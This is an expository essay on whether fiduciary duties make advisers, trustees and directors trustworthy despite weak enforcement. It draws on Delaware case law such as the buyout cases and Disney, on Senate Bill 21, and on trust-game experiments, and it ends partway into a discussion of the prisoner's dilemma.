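# Does fiduciary law make people trustworthy without enforcement?

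## What fiduciary duty demands and how it could work without penalties

A fiduciary holds power over someone else's affairs and must, by law, use it for that person's benefit. Trustees, guardians, company directors, lawyers and agents are fiduciaries, and so are many financial advisers and, in much of their work, doctors. The person they serve is called the beneficiary, or the principal if the fiduciary is an agent. Russell and Laby, in *The Decline and Rise of Fiduciary Obligations in Business*, trace fiduciary duties in trust law to England more than 500 years ago. Courts and legislatures have since extended them to company law, pensions and the investment business.

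Lawyers disagree about what sort of duties these are. In *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928), a dispute between two partners in a New York property venture, Judge Benjamin Cardozo held fiduciaries to "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive". The law-and-economics scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel wrote in 1993 that fiduciary duties "have no moral footing" and are the same as any other contractual promise. The disagreement matters in practice because much fiduciary misconduct is never discovered. If the duties work only through the threat of a lawsuit, they should work rather badly. Some scholars think they work better than that, because they make people aware of the role they have taken on and prompt them to care about someone else's interests. On that view, fiduciary law can make people more trustworthy, meaning that they serve the interests of someone who relies on them even when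 they could gain by not doing so.

### Loyalty and care

Suppose an adviser is choosing between two funds for a client's savings. The cheap fund is better for the client. The commission fund charges more and passes part of the charge to the adviser. Compared with the cheap fund, it leaves the client $100 worse off and earns the adviser $80 more. The client hired an adviser because they cannot tell which fund is better.

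The duty of loyalty governs the temptation of that $80. *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law* (Sitkoff, 2014) describes this duty as a ban on misappropriation together with rules on conflicts of interest that require the fiduciary to act in the "best" or even "sole" interests of the principal. So the adviser should recommend the cheap fund. A client may consent to a conflict, but only after full and fair disclosure, and even then the adviser must act in good faith and deal fairly.

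The duty of care requires competence, judged by what a reasonable or prudent person would do in like circumstances. People with special skills are expected to use them. An adviser who never looked up the charges and picked the commission fund by mistake may well have broken the duty of care without being disloyal. In the United States, federal law imposes both duties on investment advisers, who are regulated by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) includes in the duty of care the duties to give advice in the client's best interest and to monitor throughout the relationship.

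The duty of loyalty is stricter for trustees than for company directors. A trustee who buys property from the trust commits a breach even when acting in good faith and offering the highest price; the court makes "no further inquiry" (Kelly, *On Disgorgement and Punitive Damages in Trust Law*, 2022). A director, however, can often do business with the company once disinterested colleagues approve (DeMott, *The Domains of Loyalty*, 2021).

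Both duties are also vague, because nobody can write down beforehand what an adviser should do in every market. The law therefore sets a general standard, and a court decides afterwards what the two sides would have agreed to if they had considered the situation. More specific rules develop alongside the general duties. Trustees, for example, must keep adequate records and must not mix trust property with their own.

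### Why enforcement is weak

Sitkoff starts from what economists call an agency problem, which arises when one person engages another to make decisions that affect the first person's welfare and that the first person cannot fully observe. None of the obvious remedies fully solves it. Taking away an adviser's discretion also takes away the expertise the client is paying for. Monitoring the adviser requires knowledge the client lacks. Results are a poor guide because a bad year may come from bad advice or a bad market. Commission helps only partly. A real estate agent on a 5 percent commission has no reason to do extra work that costs the agent $100 and raises the price of a house by $1,000, because the agent would earn only $50 from it.

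Under fiduciary law, therefore, the fiduciary acts first and the principal can complain later. Kelly lists the obstacles to complaint in trust law, and much of the list also applies to an adviser's client. The beneficiary has to notice a loss, connect it with a wrong, prove the wrong in court and find the suit worth its cost. Many beneficiaries are children or people with little financial knowledge, and the person who set up the trust may have restricted what they can learn about it. The trustee's legal fees come out of the trust fund, while a beneficiary who sues may still depend on that trustee for future payments. Kelly knows of no reliable data on how often trustees escape liability. The nearest figure Kelly cites is a detection rate of about 30 percent for fraud, and there are reasons to expect a lower rate for trustees.

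Trustees who are caught may not have to pay either. Kelly recounts the scandal at the Bishop Estate, a huge charitable trust in Hawaii, where a newspaper exposé, a state investigation and a tax audit revealed mismanagement and fraud. The attorney general was preparing to sue the trustees for nearly $200 million. They lost their positions but returned no money, because they settled the case with an insurance policy bought with the estate's own funds.

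Company directors run even less risk. Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, lets a company remove its directors' personal financial liability for breaches of the duty of care, and such provisions are now widespread. Russell and Laby call the likelihood that a director will pay anything for a fiduciary breach "very low". Regulators can step in where private suits fail, but they also reach a limited number of cases. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), SEC enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal year 2026 and monetary relief fell to about $1.1 billion. Those totals include other kinds of cases, and a falling count can reflect an agency's priorities, so we can't use them to work out how often fiduciary breaches are detected.

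### When the threat of a penalty fails

A fiduciary who cares only about money will commit a breach when the gain is larger than the expected penalty. If G is the gain, p the probability of having to pay and D the amount, breach pays when

G > p × D.

Kelly's example of a trustee uses the same numbers as the adviser's choice above, a gain of $80 and a harm of $100. If the adviser is certain to pay damages of $100, selling the commission fund loses money. If the chance of paying is 25 percent, the expected penalty is $25, and the adviser comes out $55 ahead on average. Damages of $100 stop this adviser only if the chance of paying is at least 80 percent.

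The textbook solution is to multiply the damages by 1/p. If p is 25 percent, the court would award $400, including $300 in punitive damages, which would raise the expected penalty to $100. Courts generally do not do this. Those that award punitive damages against fiduciaries tend to reserve them for "egregious" breaches, whereas by Kelly's reasoning the award should be larger the harder the breach is to detect.

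Disgorgement, which strips fiduciaries of their profit, has a sharper version of the same weakness. In Kelly's second example, the trustee gains $120 and faces a 20 percent chance of having to hand it over, an expected cost of $24. More generally, a fiduciary who gains G and has a probability p of being caught and made to give it up keeps (1 − p) × G on average, which is above zero whenever detection is less than certain. Disgorgement alone therefore can't deter a purely calculating fiduciary who has some chance of getting away with it.

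Penalties may still deter in practice, because D can include a career as well as damages. An adviser who would lose $100,000 in future earnings has reason to refuse the $80 even if the chance of exposure is one in a thousand. Deterrence also depends on the adviser's own estimate of p. *Do Constructive Trusts Deter Disloyalty?* (Hicks, 2018) draws on behavioral science to assess a remedy by which a court treats an asset that the fiduciary gained through disloyalty as the principal's own. It argues that fiduciaries contemplating disloyalty generally don't know how the remedy works, that those who do may not respond to it because of how they perceive the risk of detection, and that the added deterrence is probably negligible. But an adviser may also greatly overestimate the chance of discovery, for example after an alarming compliance course. Weak enforcement makes it possible that good conduct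 has some other cause, but doesn't prove that it does.

### Three routes that need no penalty

Suppose that letting the client down would also trouble the adviser's conscience, and that the adviser would give up m dollars to avoid that. The adviser then gains from a breach only when G > p × D + m. With the 25 percent chance of paying $100, any m above $55 is enough to prevent the breach. The law could matter by creating this reluctance, strengthening it, or bringing it to mind at the right moment.

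Being called a fiduciary may lead an adviser to ask which fund the client ought to own rather than which fund the client will buy. Researchers call it social framing when a description like this changes people's behavior without changing their payoffs. DeMott points to the moral language of fiduciary law, in which judges speak of "betrayal" and "disloyalty" where an ordinary contract case would involve only a breach. DeMott also cites Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout for the idea that law can frame a relationship as one that calls for trustworthy behavior. Framing could work within minutes, but it could also wear off as soon as the reminder is gone.

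*Coordinating expectations.* A public rule gives both sides the same idea of what is normal. In 2020 the financial firm Charles Schwab ran newspaper advertisements that asked, "Is your financial advisor a fiduciary?", and DeMott takes them as a sign that the label is informative to clients. Clients who know the label may ask about commissions, firms may build their training on it, and advisers may assume that their colleagues follow it. The rule can become a focal point, an outcome people settle on because each expects the others to. This should help most where an adviser is willing but unsure, for instance about whether to mention a commission before the client asks. It helps less with the choice between the two funds, because the adviser still gains $80 by departing from what everyone expects and the client still cannot see the departure. Shared expectations must then be backed by conscience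 or fear.

Over years of training and work, people may *internalize* a norm, which means they follow it for its own sake, even when nobody is watching. An adviser who has internalized loyalty should remain loyal in a new firm, without reminders, and when more than $80 is at stake. Under conditional compliance, by contrast, a person follows the norm only if someone would notice a violation. The law's contribution to internalization is hard to isolate because families, schools and professions teach much the same thing, though DeMott argues that a legal duty can reinforce, or "crowd in", loyalty that people already feel.

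The routes can also run together. A reminder of the role may move only those people who had internalized the norm beforehand.

### Other explanations for good conduct

An adviser who recommends the cheap fund may do it for reasons other than a sense of duty. The most obvious is fear of liability, which depends more on what the adviser believes about enforcement than on enforcement itself.

Reputation is another safeguard. It reaches further than a lawsuit because clients and colleagues can act on suspicions that would never stand up in court, but they must still suspect something. DeMott doubts that it is dependable. When the painter Mark Rothko died in 1970, his three executors transferred 798 of his paintings to a gallery with which two of them had financial ties. A court removed the executors and awarded damages. Afterwards the gallery resigned from its trade association under pressure,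 and the executor who was himself a painter could not find a leading gallery to represent him. The executors knew the art market well, but the prospect of disgrace had not stopped them. DeMott also cites the historian Emily Kadens, whose work on English merchants of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries shows that even a public guilty verdict for fraud did not necessarily ruin a business. Such cases show that reputation can fail, but not how often it succeeds, because the executors whom it kept honest never appeared in court. Reputation also depends partly on the law, since the art world learned of the Rothko sale from the verdict.

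Fiduciary duty could also work through self-selection. People who already put clients first may look for jobs that require it, and people who prefer to sell may avoid them. Advisers who owe a fiduciary duty could then behave very differently from salespeople who do not, even if the duty had never changed anyone's behavior. Selection may also work against clients, since a position of trust can attract people looking for someone to cheat.

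Researchers can best separate these explanations by removing the penalty while keeping the norm, or by comparing the same people before and after they enter the role.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same duty with and without a penalty | Fear of liability | Reputation; people who wrongly believe that a penalty remains |
| Choices that nobody can trace to the person | Reputation, and fear of liability | Self-selection |
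| The same people before and after they take up the role | Self-selection | Liability, reputation, and anything else that changed in those years |
| A random draw of who gets the role or the reminder | Self-selection | A wish to please the experimenter; whether the effect lasts |

Laboratory experiments can offer anonymity and random draws, but usually with small sums at stake. Studies of working professionals involve real clients and real temptations, but those professionals also face legal liability and risks to their reputation. A finding that appears in both settings is much better evidence than a strong result in only one.

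Distinguishing the three routes requires further evidence. If an effect disappears when the reminder is removed, framing is the more likely cause. If it appears only when both sides know the rule, that suggests coordination. The best sign of internalization is that people still follow the duty in private, long after the last reminder.

### Whether loyalty needs the right motive

Suppose the adviser recommends the cheap fund after flipping a coin, or because the commission fund has suspended its commission for the month. The client gets the right product, but people disagree about whether the adviser has been loyal, and the answer affects what a study should count as success.

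Oliver Wendell Holmes held that under the common law in general, a man may have "as bad a heart as he chooses" so long as his conduct stays within the rules. By contrast, Galoob and Leib (2018), in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, argue that the law already judges how fiduciaries think. In their account, loyalty governs how fiduciaries deliberate and how their deliberation connects to their actions. It also requires robustness, meaning that a commitment must survive at least some changes in circumstances.

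The evidence is a series of cases and legal rules. An Alaskan lawyer named Friedman paid himself $15,000 in fees and expenses from a trust account too early, and the court found a breach although no client had lost anything. In the Delaware case *Nine Systems*, directors issued new equity at a fair price but still breached their duties because the process was unfair. The controlling group had held meetings on the Sabbath and Jewish holidays, when it knew the one independent director could not attend. An agent who decides by coin flip fails to act in good faith, even if an honest attempt at an informed decision would have led to the same choice. Many courts will not let a lawyer drop a client to sue that client on behalf of a richer one, which lawyers call dropping the client "like a hot potato".

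These examples are not equally strong. Friedman's early withdrawal was forbidden conduct, whatever he was thinking. Scheduling a meeting to keep a colleague away and failing to gather information before a decision are also conduct. The saboteur is a better test, because a saboteur may give the same advice as a loyal person. In the English case *Item Software v. Fassihi*, a director urged his company to bargain hard with its main supplier while secretly urging the supplier to end the relationship and deal with a company of his own. The advice was defensible, but the court held him liable for failing to disclose his scheme. This suggests that judges care about motive but prefer to address it through something a person did or failed to do. Galoob and Leib also accept that a lawyer may hate a client without being disloyal, as long as the hatred does not drive the lawyer's actions.

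DeMott takes the more modest position that fiduciary law requires people to act "as if" they were trustworthy and free of conflicts, whatever their actual motives, and that this requirement is what allows a skeptical client to hire an adviser at all. DeMott also criticizes a later paper, from 2020, in which Galoob and Leib call an action disloyal if its motives are incompatible with giving the beneficiary's interests weight of their own. That account allows a fiduciary to have other motives too, such as earning a commission. But its examples come from criminal defense lawyers, and DeMott doubts that it applies to every fiduciary. Employees, for example, can secretly plan to leave and compete with their employer without breaching any duty, though the employer may well feel betrayed, as long as they do not misuse its property or confidential information.

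By DeMott's standard, an adviser who recommends the cheap fund only out of fear of the compliance department has done what the law requires. Galoob and Leib would want to know what the same adviser would do if the commission doubled. The two standards differ less in practice when nobody is watching, because advisers who don't care about the client then have little reason to act "as if" they did. This makes robustness the most practical thing to measure. A researcher cannot see a motive, but can raise the commission, remove the observer and record whether the recommendation changes.

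## Delaware judges who criticize directors without holding them liable

Directors of large companies incorporated in Delaware are a fairly good example of people who owe a duty but hardly ever pay for breaking it, so their behavior can help show what a duty does without a penalty. Shareholders who think a board has failed them can sue in the state's Court of Chancery, where judges decide cases without juries. The judges often write long and sometimes scathing opinions about how the directors behaved, and then decline to make them pay.

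In *Saints and Sinners*, the law professor Edward Rock (1997) called these opinions "corporate law sermons" and suggested that Delaware's judges work more like preachers than like policemen. Rock saw lawsuits, boards and the threat of a takeover as weak checks on senior managers, yet most managers seemed to do a fairly good job. Ordinary employees learn what is expected of them from bosses and colleagues, but nobody supervises senior managers in that way. Rock proposed that the courts supply some of the missing gossip and criticism. The audience is small enough to make this plausible. In the 1990s it consisted of four to five thousand directors of large public companies and a small group of specialist lawyers, mostly in New York and Wilmington.

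### Fifteen cases about buyouts

Rock tested the idea on management buyouts, in which managers use borrowed money to buy their own company from its public shareholders. The managers want to pay a low price, but they owe the shareholders a high one. The board usually hands the negotiation to a special committee of directors who have no stake in the deal, though they may have worked with the managers for years. In the early 1980s it was not obvious what such a committee should do. Many directors thought that a sale to trusted managers at a fair price would protect the company from corporate raiders. Others thought that shareholders should get the highest price anyone would pay. A decent person could hold either view, so honesty alone did not settle what the committee should do.

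The judges decided case by case and never laid down a rule. In *EAC Industries* (1985), the court stopped a chief executive from diluting a new majority shareholder by issuing stock to an employee plan that he and two subordinates controlled. In *Restaurant Associates* (1987), the court praised a special committee that had also proposed to issue stock, this time to dilute the managers' 48 percent, because the committee was trying to attract a rival bid. The two proposals were similar except in their purpose, so a lawyer who reads both opinions learns much more about what judges mean by good faith than about issuing stock.

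The study's villains are Edward Evans and William Reilly, who ran the publisher Macmillan. They planned a restructuring that would have given them control without their investing new money. The bank advising the supposedly independent committee had spent more than 500 hours working with management before the committee existed. After a court blocked the plan, the two men favored a bid from the buyout firm KKR, which offered management a stake. Evans secretly told KKR what its rival Robert Maxwell had bid. Delaware's supreme court called the board "torpid, if not supine" and struck down an agreement that protected KKR's bid, and Maxwell got the company.

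The court let the deal in *Fort Howard* (1988) go ahead, so that case is more useful for judging whether criticism works on its own. The chief executive of Fort Howard, a paper company, wanted to buy it. He chose a law school classmate to chair the special committee and in effect also chose the committee's lawyer, Peter Atkins of Skadden Arps. The committee kept the managers' interest in buying the company secret until rumors reached the market, and accepted their offer without actively seeking others. Eight potential buyers then asked for and received information, but none bid. Chancellor William Allen, the head of the court, refused to stop the sale but listed the features that would make "a suspicious mind" uneasy.

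About two months later, Atkins was advising another special committee, in the buyout of RJR Nabisco, the largest buyout up to that time. This time the company's chairman, who was not an executive, had brought him in. The board announced the managers' plan the next day, and the committee ran an auction. The managers had first suggested $75 a share, and KKR won with a bid of about $110. The court approved of nearly everything the committee had done.

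The contrast is striking because the lawyer and the kind of deal were the same, but it involves only one lawyer. RJR Nabisco also had a more independent chairman, and its size guaranteed attention from the press and other bidders. Rock admits that nobody will ever know whether Atkins wanted to avoid another scolding or to make sure the deal survived in court.

There was little litigation overall. Rock counted about 400 leveraged buyouts of public companies between 1981 and 1990, worth $162 billion, and managers took part in many of them. Only 15 management buyouts led to a Delaware opinion, and the Court of Chancery stopped the transaction in just two of those. No case ended in an award of damages. Shareholders received about $79 million in six settlements, but the amounts hardly tracked how badly directors had behaved, since $57 million went to the shareholders of RJR Nabisco, whose committee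 the court had praised.

Practice changed unevenly. In *Formica* (1989), the chairman of the special committee insisted on offering the company to other buyers instead of relying on a banker's estimate of its value. In *American Home Shield*, later that year, the court found no sign that anyone had seriously looked for other buyers in the same industry. Rock suspected that the message had not reached smaller companies outside the circle of the leading law firms. The judges' expectations were rising too. In 1990 the court refused to dismiss claims against the *Restaurant Associates* committee it had praised three years earlier, because the committee had accepted a lower price after the 1987 stock market crash without looking for another buyer.

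### How the stories reach the boardroom

Rock looked for evidence that the opinions reached directors. The *Wall Street Journal* covered the Macmillan rulings at length, but criticism in cases where the deal went through mostly went unreported. One Wall Street lawyer told Rock, "We're afraid of what the press says," and was much less worried about the judges. In a speech to securities lawyers, later published, Allen also compared good and bad committees and told their advisers to be ready to lose future business from the managers.

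Law firms' memos to their clients should have been the best evidence for the theory, but Rock thought they gave it relatively little direct support. Rock collected memos from three firms with busy takeover practices and found that only Wachtell Lipton had discussed directors' duties in buyouts in any detail. Its memo ran to 66 single-spaced pages and consisted largely of the facts of past cases. That supports the idea that the stories are the guidance, since experienced lawyers saw no way to condense them. The memo doesn't show what lawyers told boards in private, or whether the boards listened. Rock planned to interview lawyers and directors.

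### The Disney case

In 1995 Michael Eisner, the chairman and chief executive of the Walt Disney Company, hired the talent agent Michael Ovitz, a friend of nearly 25 years, as its president. Ovitz lasted 14 months. Disney had no grounds to dismiss him for misconduct, so his contract entitled him to severance worth about $130 million. Shareholders sued the directors. After a 37-day trial, Chancellor William Chandler (2005) cleared all of them in *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation*.

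Chandler harshly criticized some of the people he cleared. Eisner had agreed on terms with Ovitz and announced the appointment before the board voted, and he had filled that board with friends and acquaintances. The director who negotiated the contract for Disney was Eisner's personal lawyer. Chandler accused Eisner of enthroning himself as "the omnipotent and infallible monarch of his personal Magic Kingdom". At one meeting, Disney's general counsel had kept quiet while a director wrongly told a committee that the company owed Ovitz a $7.5 million bonus. The general counsel explained that he had not wanted to embarrass a colleague, and Chandler called this excuse "pathetic".

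None of this was a breach. In Delaware, carelessness violates the duty of care only if it is gross negligence, which judges have described as reckless indifference or conduct outside the bounds of reason. Eisner knew Ovitz's career, knew that Disney needed a second-in-command, and sincerely believed that Ovitz would be good for the company. He had kept the rest of the board poorly informed, but he was the best informed director, so he was the hardest to call careless. Chandler concluded that the directors had been at most ordinarily negligent in hiring Ovitz.

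The shareholders appealed and lost in the Delaware Supreme Court, in *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2006). The judges also described what a well-run compensation committee would have done. Every member would have received a spreadsheet, prepared with an expert's help, showing what Ovitz could collect in each foreseeable situation, including dismissal without cause in any of the contract's first five years. Someone who understood the figures would have explained them, and the committee would have included the spreadsheet in its minutes.

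Disney's committee had instead met for an hour, with other items on the agenda, and worked from a summary of the contract. One member testified that he had shared his own spreadsheets, but two of the other three could not remember whether they had seen them. The Delaware Supreme Court found this untidy but sufficient. It also said that a better process would have left nothing to litigate about what the committee knew. Because the lawsuit had lasted more than nine years, that comment gave other boards a selfish reason to follow the advice.

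Law firms quickly passed the case on to their clients. Paul, Weiss added in the headline of *Delaware Chancery Court in Disney Affirms Business Judgment Rule Deference* (2005) that falling short of best practices is not the same as a breach. Perkins Coie put the criticism first in its title, *Delaware Court Disney Directors Breached Aspirational Ideals* (2005). Dorsey & Whitney wrote in *Lessons from Disney World* (2005) that the decision should reassure directors in many ways, and that companies should regularly review their bylaws and committee charters. Potter Anderson's *Disney for Deal Lawyers* (2006) applied the lessons to mergers and other large transactions. Boards' advisers therefore heard the criticism along with the news that the directors had not been held liable.

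### Why criticism so seldom becomes liability

The usual terms for this gap come from a 1993 article by the law professor Melvin Eisenberg. A *standard of conduct* tells directors how they should behave. A *standard of review* tells a judge when to hold them liable or undo what they did. The two are much the same for motorists, since a driver who carelessly hurts a pedestrian has to pay. Directors of Delaware corporations owe the usual duty of care, but Delaware judges hold them liable only for something much worse than ordinary carelessness.

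The business judgment rule separates the two standards. Judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, the court does not consider whether the decision was wise. If the shareholder succeeds, the directors must prove that the transaction was entirely fair to the company and its shareholders.

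The reason for such deference, which Chandler takes from an earlier opinion, is that the threat of liability can deter directors from taking risks that are good for shareholders. Suppose a project has a 60 percent chance of earning a company $100 million and a 40 percent chance of losing it $50 million. On average it earns $40 million, so shareholders should want it. A director who owns one ten-thousandth of the company stands to gain $4,000 on average. But suppose that, if the project fails, there is a 1 percent chance that a court will make this director pay for the whole loss. The expected cost to the director is 0.4 × 0.01 × $50 million, or $200,000, so a director who thought only of money would vote against the project.

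In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court showed that the presumption had limits. The directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, had approved its sale at a two-hour meeting, relying on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. The sale price was well above the market price, but the court found the directors grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves. The case settled for $23.5 million.

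The decision alarmed boards, and the next year Delaware's legislature added Section 102(b)(7) to its corporation statute, which lets corporations waive directors' liability for lapses of care. These waivers are now widespread, but they cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct or improper personal gain. Chandler notes that judges can also still issue injunctions over a lack of care.

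The waiver reduces a careless director's damages, D, to nearly zero in the earlier condition for a profitable breach, G > p × D + m. The gain, G, may be only an evening saved by not reading a contract, but that is enough to make the breach profitable unless conscience, reputation or the nuisance of a lawsuit outweighs it.

Directors also rarely pay for wrongs that the waiver does not cover. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies, meaning those who were not also executives, paid damages or settlements with their own money. In the two best-known cases, ten former Enron directors paid $13 million and twelve former WorldCom directors paid about $25 million. Both companies had collapsed after accounting frauds, and the claims were mainly about misleading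 investors rather than fiduciary duty. In most other suits that led to a payment, insurers or the company paid.

### Norms, reputation or good legal advice

In *Corporate Law and Social Norms* (1999), Eisenberg argued that directors had become more careful since the mid-1980s even though the threat of liability for carelessness had shrunk. He credited a change in what the business world expected of directors, which opinions such as *Van Gorkom* helped bring about. Some directors came to hold the new standard as their own, while others followed it to keep their peers' respect. Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout similarly read the duty of care as a message about how to behave.

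The legislature permitted the waiver in 1986, and the clearest improvement in special committees for buyouts came in 1988 and 1989, so fear of paying damages is an unlikely explanation. Fear of losing the deal explains the improvement much better. A lawyer who learns from *Fort Howard* that a judge disliked the secrecy will advise openness next time, because the next judge might block the sale. The directors may take that advice without caring about shareholders any more than before.

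Marcel Kahan made this kind of objection in *The Limited Significance of Norms for Corporate Governance* (2001), arguing that self-interest, including concern for one's reputation, can explain much of what other scholars had attributed to norms. Rock had already conceded part of the point. Directors who win a case but are criticized by the judge may expect a stricter ruling next time. They may also have to pay more to settle, because the criticism suggests that the judge will not dismiss the remaining claims. Or they may adopt the standard as their own. Rock's cases don't show how much each of these explanations matters.

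Roy Shapira argues in *A Reputational Theory of Corporate Law* (2015) that litigation mainly produces information. A lawsuit brings out emails and testimony, and the judge's account lets investors, journalists and other boards see who behaved badly. The later careers of the two Macmillan executives give this theory mixed support. Evans seems to have retired from public life. Reilly later built a publishing group for KKR, the bidder he had favored, and joined the board of a large chemicals company.

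Delaware's opinions can't separate concern for reputation from an internalized duty, because they describe only conduct that came to light.

Lisa Fairfax, in *Spare the Rod, Spoil the Director?* (2005), doubted that softer pressures could keep directors to their duties without a real prospect of liability. The buyout cases are a weak reply to her, because the judges there could back their criticism by stopping a deal. *Disney* comes closer to criticism alone, since Ovitz had already been paid when the judges wrote. But the case is a poor test of how criticism affects compensation committees, because the Enron and WorldCom scandals and many new governance rules came between the hiring and the judgment, and any of these could have made committees more careful.

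In *Leaders Are Not Fiduciaries*, Kelli Alces Williams (2020) argues that the leaders of large, diverse groups cannot be fiduciaries because the group has no single interest for them to serve. Williams sees corporate leaders as closer to salespeople who offer investors a strategy and their own trustworthiness. Williams accepts that fiduciary language may encourage honorable behavior, but thinks it also misleads shareholders about how much power they have and how well the law protects them.

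The same language might make directors more careful and shareholders less careful. Chandler wrote in *Disney* that the law holds corporate decision-makers "strictly to their fiduciary duties", and a shareholder who read only that sentence might well have expected him to find the directors liable. Which effect is larger depends on how protected shareholders believe they are, and it would take a survey to learn that.

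### Fewer lawsuits after 2025

Delaware has since made some of these lawsuits harder to bring. Senate Bill 21, which became law in March 2025, deals with transactions in which a director, an officer or a controlling shareholder has a personal interest. It protects such a transaction from damages and injunctions if disinterested directors who know the material facts approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. A fair and informed vote by disinterested shareholders can have the same effect. To get this protection, a controlling shareholder taking the company private needs both kinds of approval. The law also makes it harder to challenge the independence of directors who meet stock exchange standards, and narrows the range of company records that shareholders can demand before they sue.

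Shareholders challenged the amendments, arguing that they took away the Court of Chancery's constitutional power to grant equitable relief and wrongly applied to past transactions. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments and upheld the amendments.

In *Back to Basics*, a speech given in September 2025, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) also argues for predictable rules, without naming the bill. Will complains that inquiries into friendships and charitable ties have made it hard to know in advance which directors count as independent. In Will's view, too many weak claims survive the early stages, and companies settle them because fighting would cost more. Will says that "equity polices the actor, not the act," and would have judges defer broadly to boards and save their powers for real disloyalty and bad faith.

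Rock observed that Delaware judges in the 1980s never promised to leave a board alone if it followed a particular procedure. Senate Bill 21 comes close to giving boards that assurance. Will, too, does not want directors to learn first from a judge that they lack independence. Clear rules are fairer to directors, and as a focal point they may influence smaller companies that missed the lessons of the buyout cases. But a board may also complete the required steps and do no more. Allen had warned against this in his speech to lawyers, urging special committees to "abandon the theatrical" and bargain in earnest.

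Judges can still criticize directors without a trial. In *Shoe-Town* (1988), the court refused to stop a buyout but called parts of it troublesome. The special committee in that case had been told to ignore the price. Judges must also approve class action settlements, and in *Amsted* (1988) Allen used that occasion to ask why a committee had not looked for other buyers. Judges can also give speeches, though these contain no new evidence. Chandler could describe Disney's boardroom in such detail because he had 24 witnesses and 1,033 exhibits. A judge who dismisses a case at the start has little more than the shareholders' allegations, so the judge can explain what conduct would be wrong but can't establish what anyone did.

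Lawyers can keep telling boards about Macmillan and Disney, but new kinds of transaction raise new questions. About 250 deals worth around $75 billion had already gone through by 1988, when the standards for buyouts were only becoming clear. With fewer cases, directors may wait even longer for guidance on the next kind of deal.

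## The trust game and the power of context

In a laboratory, researchers can remove the penalties and publicity that directors face in Delaware and see how much good conduct is left. The economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the best-known such experiment, the trust game, in 1995. One stranger hands money to another, who is free to keep it all. Researchers have since added fines and contracts to the game, and have had finance students and language models play it.

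### A round of the trust game

A sender and a receiver, who never learn each other's names, start with $10 each. The sender may pass any amount x to the receiver, and the experimenter triples it. The receiver then returns any amount y and the game ends. Their final payoffs are:

Sender: 10 − x + y

Receiver: 10 + 3x − y

Suppose the sender passes $5, so the receiver gets $15. If the receiver returns $6, the sender finishes with $11 and the receiver with $19, both more than the $10 they started with. But if the receiver returns nothing, the sender finishes with $5 and the receiver with $25.

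A selfish receiver returns nothing, because returning money would leave them with less and there is no later round in which they could benefit from having been kind. A sender who expects this passes nothing, and both end up with $10. This is wasteful, because passing everything would have raised their combined total from $20 to $40.

The game removes the penalty from the earlier condition for a profitable breach, G > p × D + m. With p at zero, only conscience, m, can stop a receiver from keeping the money. To keep p at zero, Berg and colleagues arranged the payments so that even the experimenters could not tell who had made which choice.

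Receivers still returned money. In the first version, senders passed $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, so they lost a little by trusting a stranger. The experimenters then showed these results to a new group before it played. The new senders passed about the same amount, $5.36, but got back $6.46. Each group had only about 30 pairs, so the increase may be partly due to chance.

*Trust Games: A Meta-Analysis* (2011), by Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin, combined results from 162 versions of the game, which had more than 23,000 participants in total. On average, senders passed about half of their money and receivers returned about 37 percent of what they received. If the experimenter triples the money, the sender breaks even when the receiver returns 33 percent. At the average rate, the sender gets back about $1.11 for each dollar sent.

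Some of this is generosity rather than trustworthiness, because some receivers would share money whether or not the other player had taken a risk on them. Economists measure plain generosity with the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum and the other has no say. *Playing the Trust Game with Other People's Money* (Kvaløy and Luzuriaga, 2012) cites several studies in which receivers in trust games behaved much like dictators.

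### Blair and Stout's theory

Blair and Stout (2001), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Behavioral Foundations of Corporate Law*, based a theory of fiduciary law on experiments of this kind. They began by observing that lawsuits and market pressure control only part of what happens inside a company. If people were as selfish as the standard economic model assumes, companies should work much worse than they do.

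Their main evidence comes from social dilemmas, games in which each player does best by being selfish but the group does best if everyone cooperates. David Sally combined the results of more than a hundred versions of these games from 1958 to 1992 in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995), and found that players cooperated about 47 percent of the time. The rate would have been close to zero if players were purely selfish and close to 100 percent if they were purely generous.

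The cooperation rate also depended heavily on circumstances. When players could talk to each other beforehand, it rose by more than 40 percentage points, even though nobody could enforce their promises. It also rose when the experimenter told players to cooperate, and fell when the experimenter told them to compete.

Blair and Stout concluded that most people have two modes. In one they look after only themselves, and in the other they also care about what happens to someone else. Social context largely determines which mode they are in. The cues include what a person in authority asks for, whether the players feel they belong to the same group, and what they expect others to do. People also become less willing to help others as the sacrifice grows.

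In this theory, fiduciary duty is one of those contexts. A director's legal role describes how a decent person uses power over other people's money, and directors who accept that description shift to caring about the shareholders. The word "fiduciary" would keep the adviser choosing between two funds from seeing the $80 commission as an ordinary business opportunity.

The theory also offers a reason for Delaware to keep a duty of care that its judges hardly enforce. Blair and Stout think that when judges describe what a careful director would have done, they change how directors understand their job, even if nobody pays damages. Exhortation might be enough for care but not for loyalty, because care may require a director to sacrifice only a few evenings for reading, while loyalty can require turning down a fortune.

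Their argument is weakest in the step from the laboratory to the law. The large effects Sally found came from conversation and direct instructions minutes before the players chose. A director may learn of the duty of care from a paragraph in a law firm's memo. The idea of two modes can also explain almost any result after the fact, since a researcher can always say that the context did or did not bring out the better mode. To test the idea, researchers have to choose a context in advance, change only that, and see whether behavior changes.

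### The same game under two names

The easiest way to do this is to rename the game. Many of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. In a typical version, both get $3 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other player gets nothing. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

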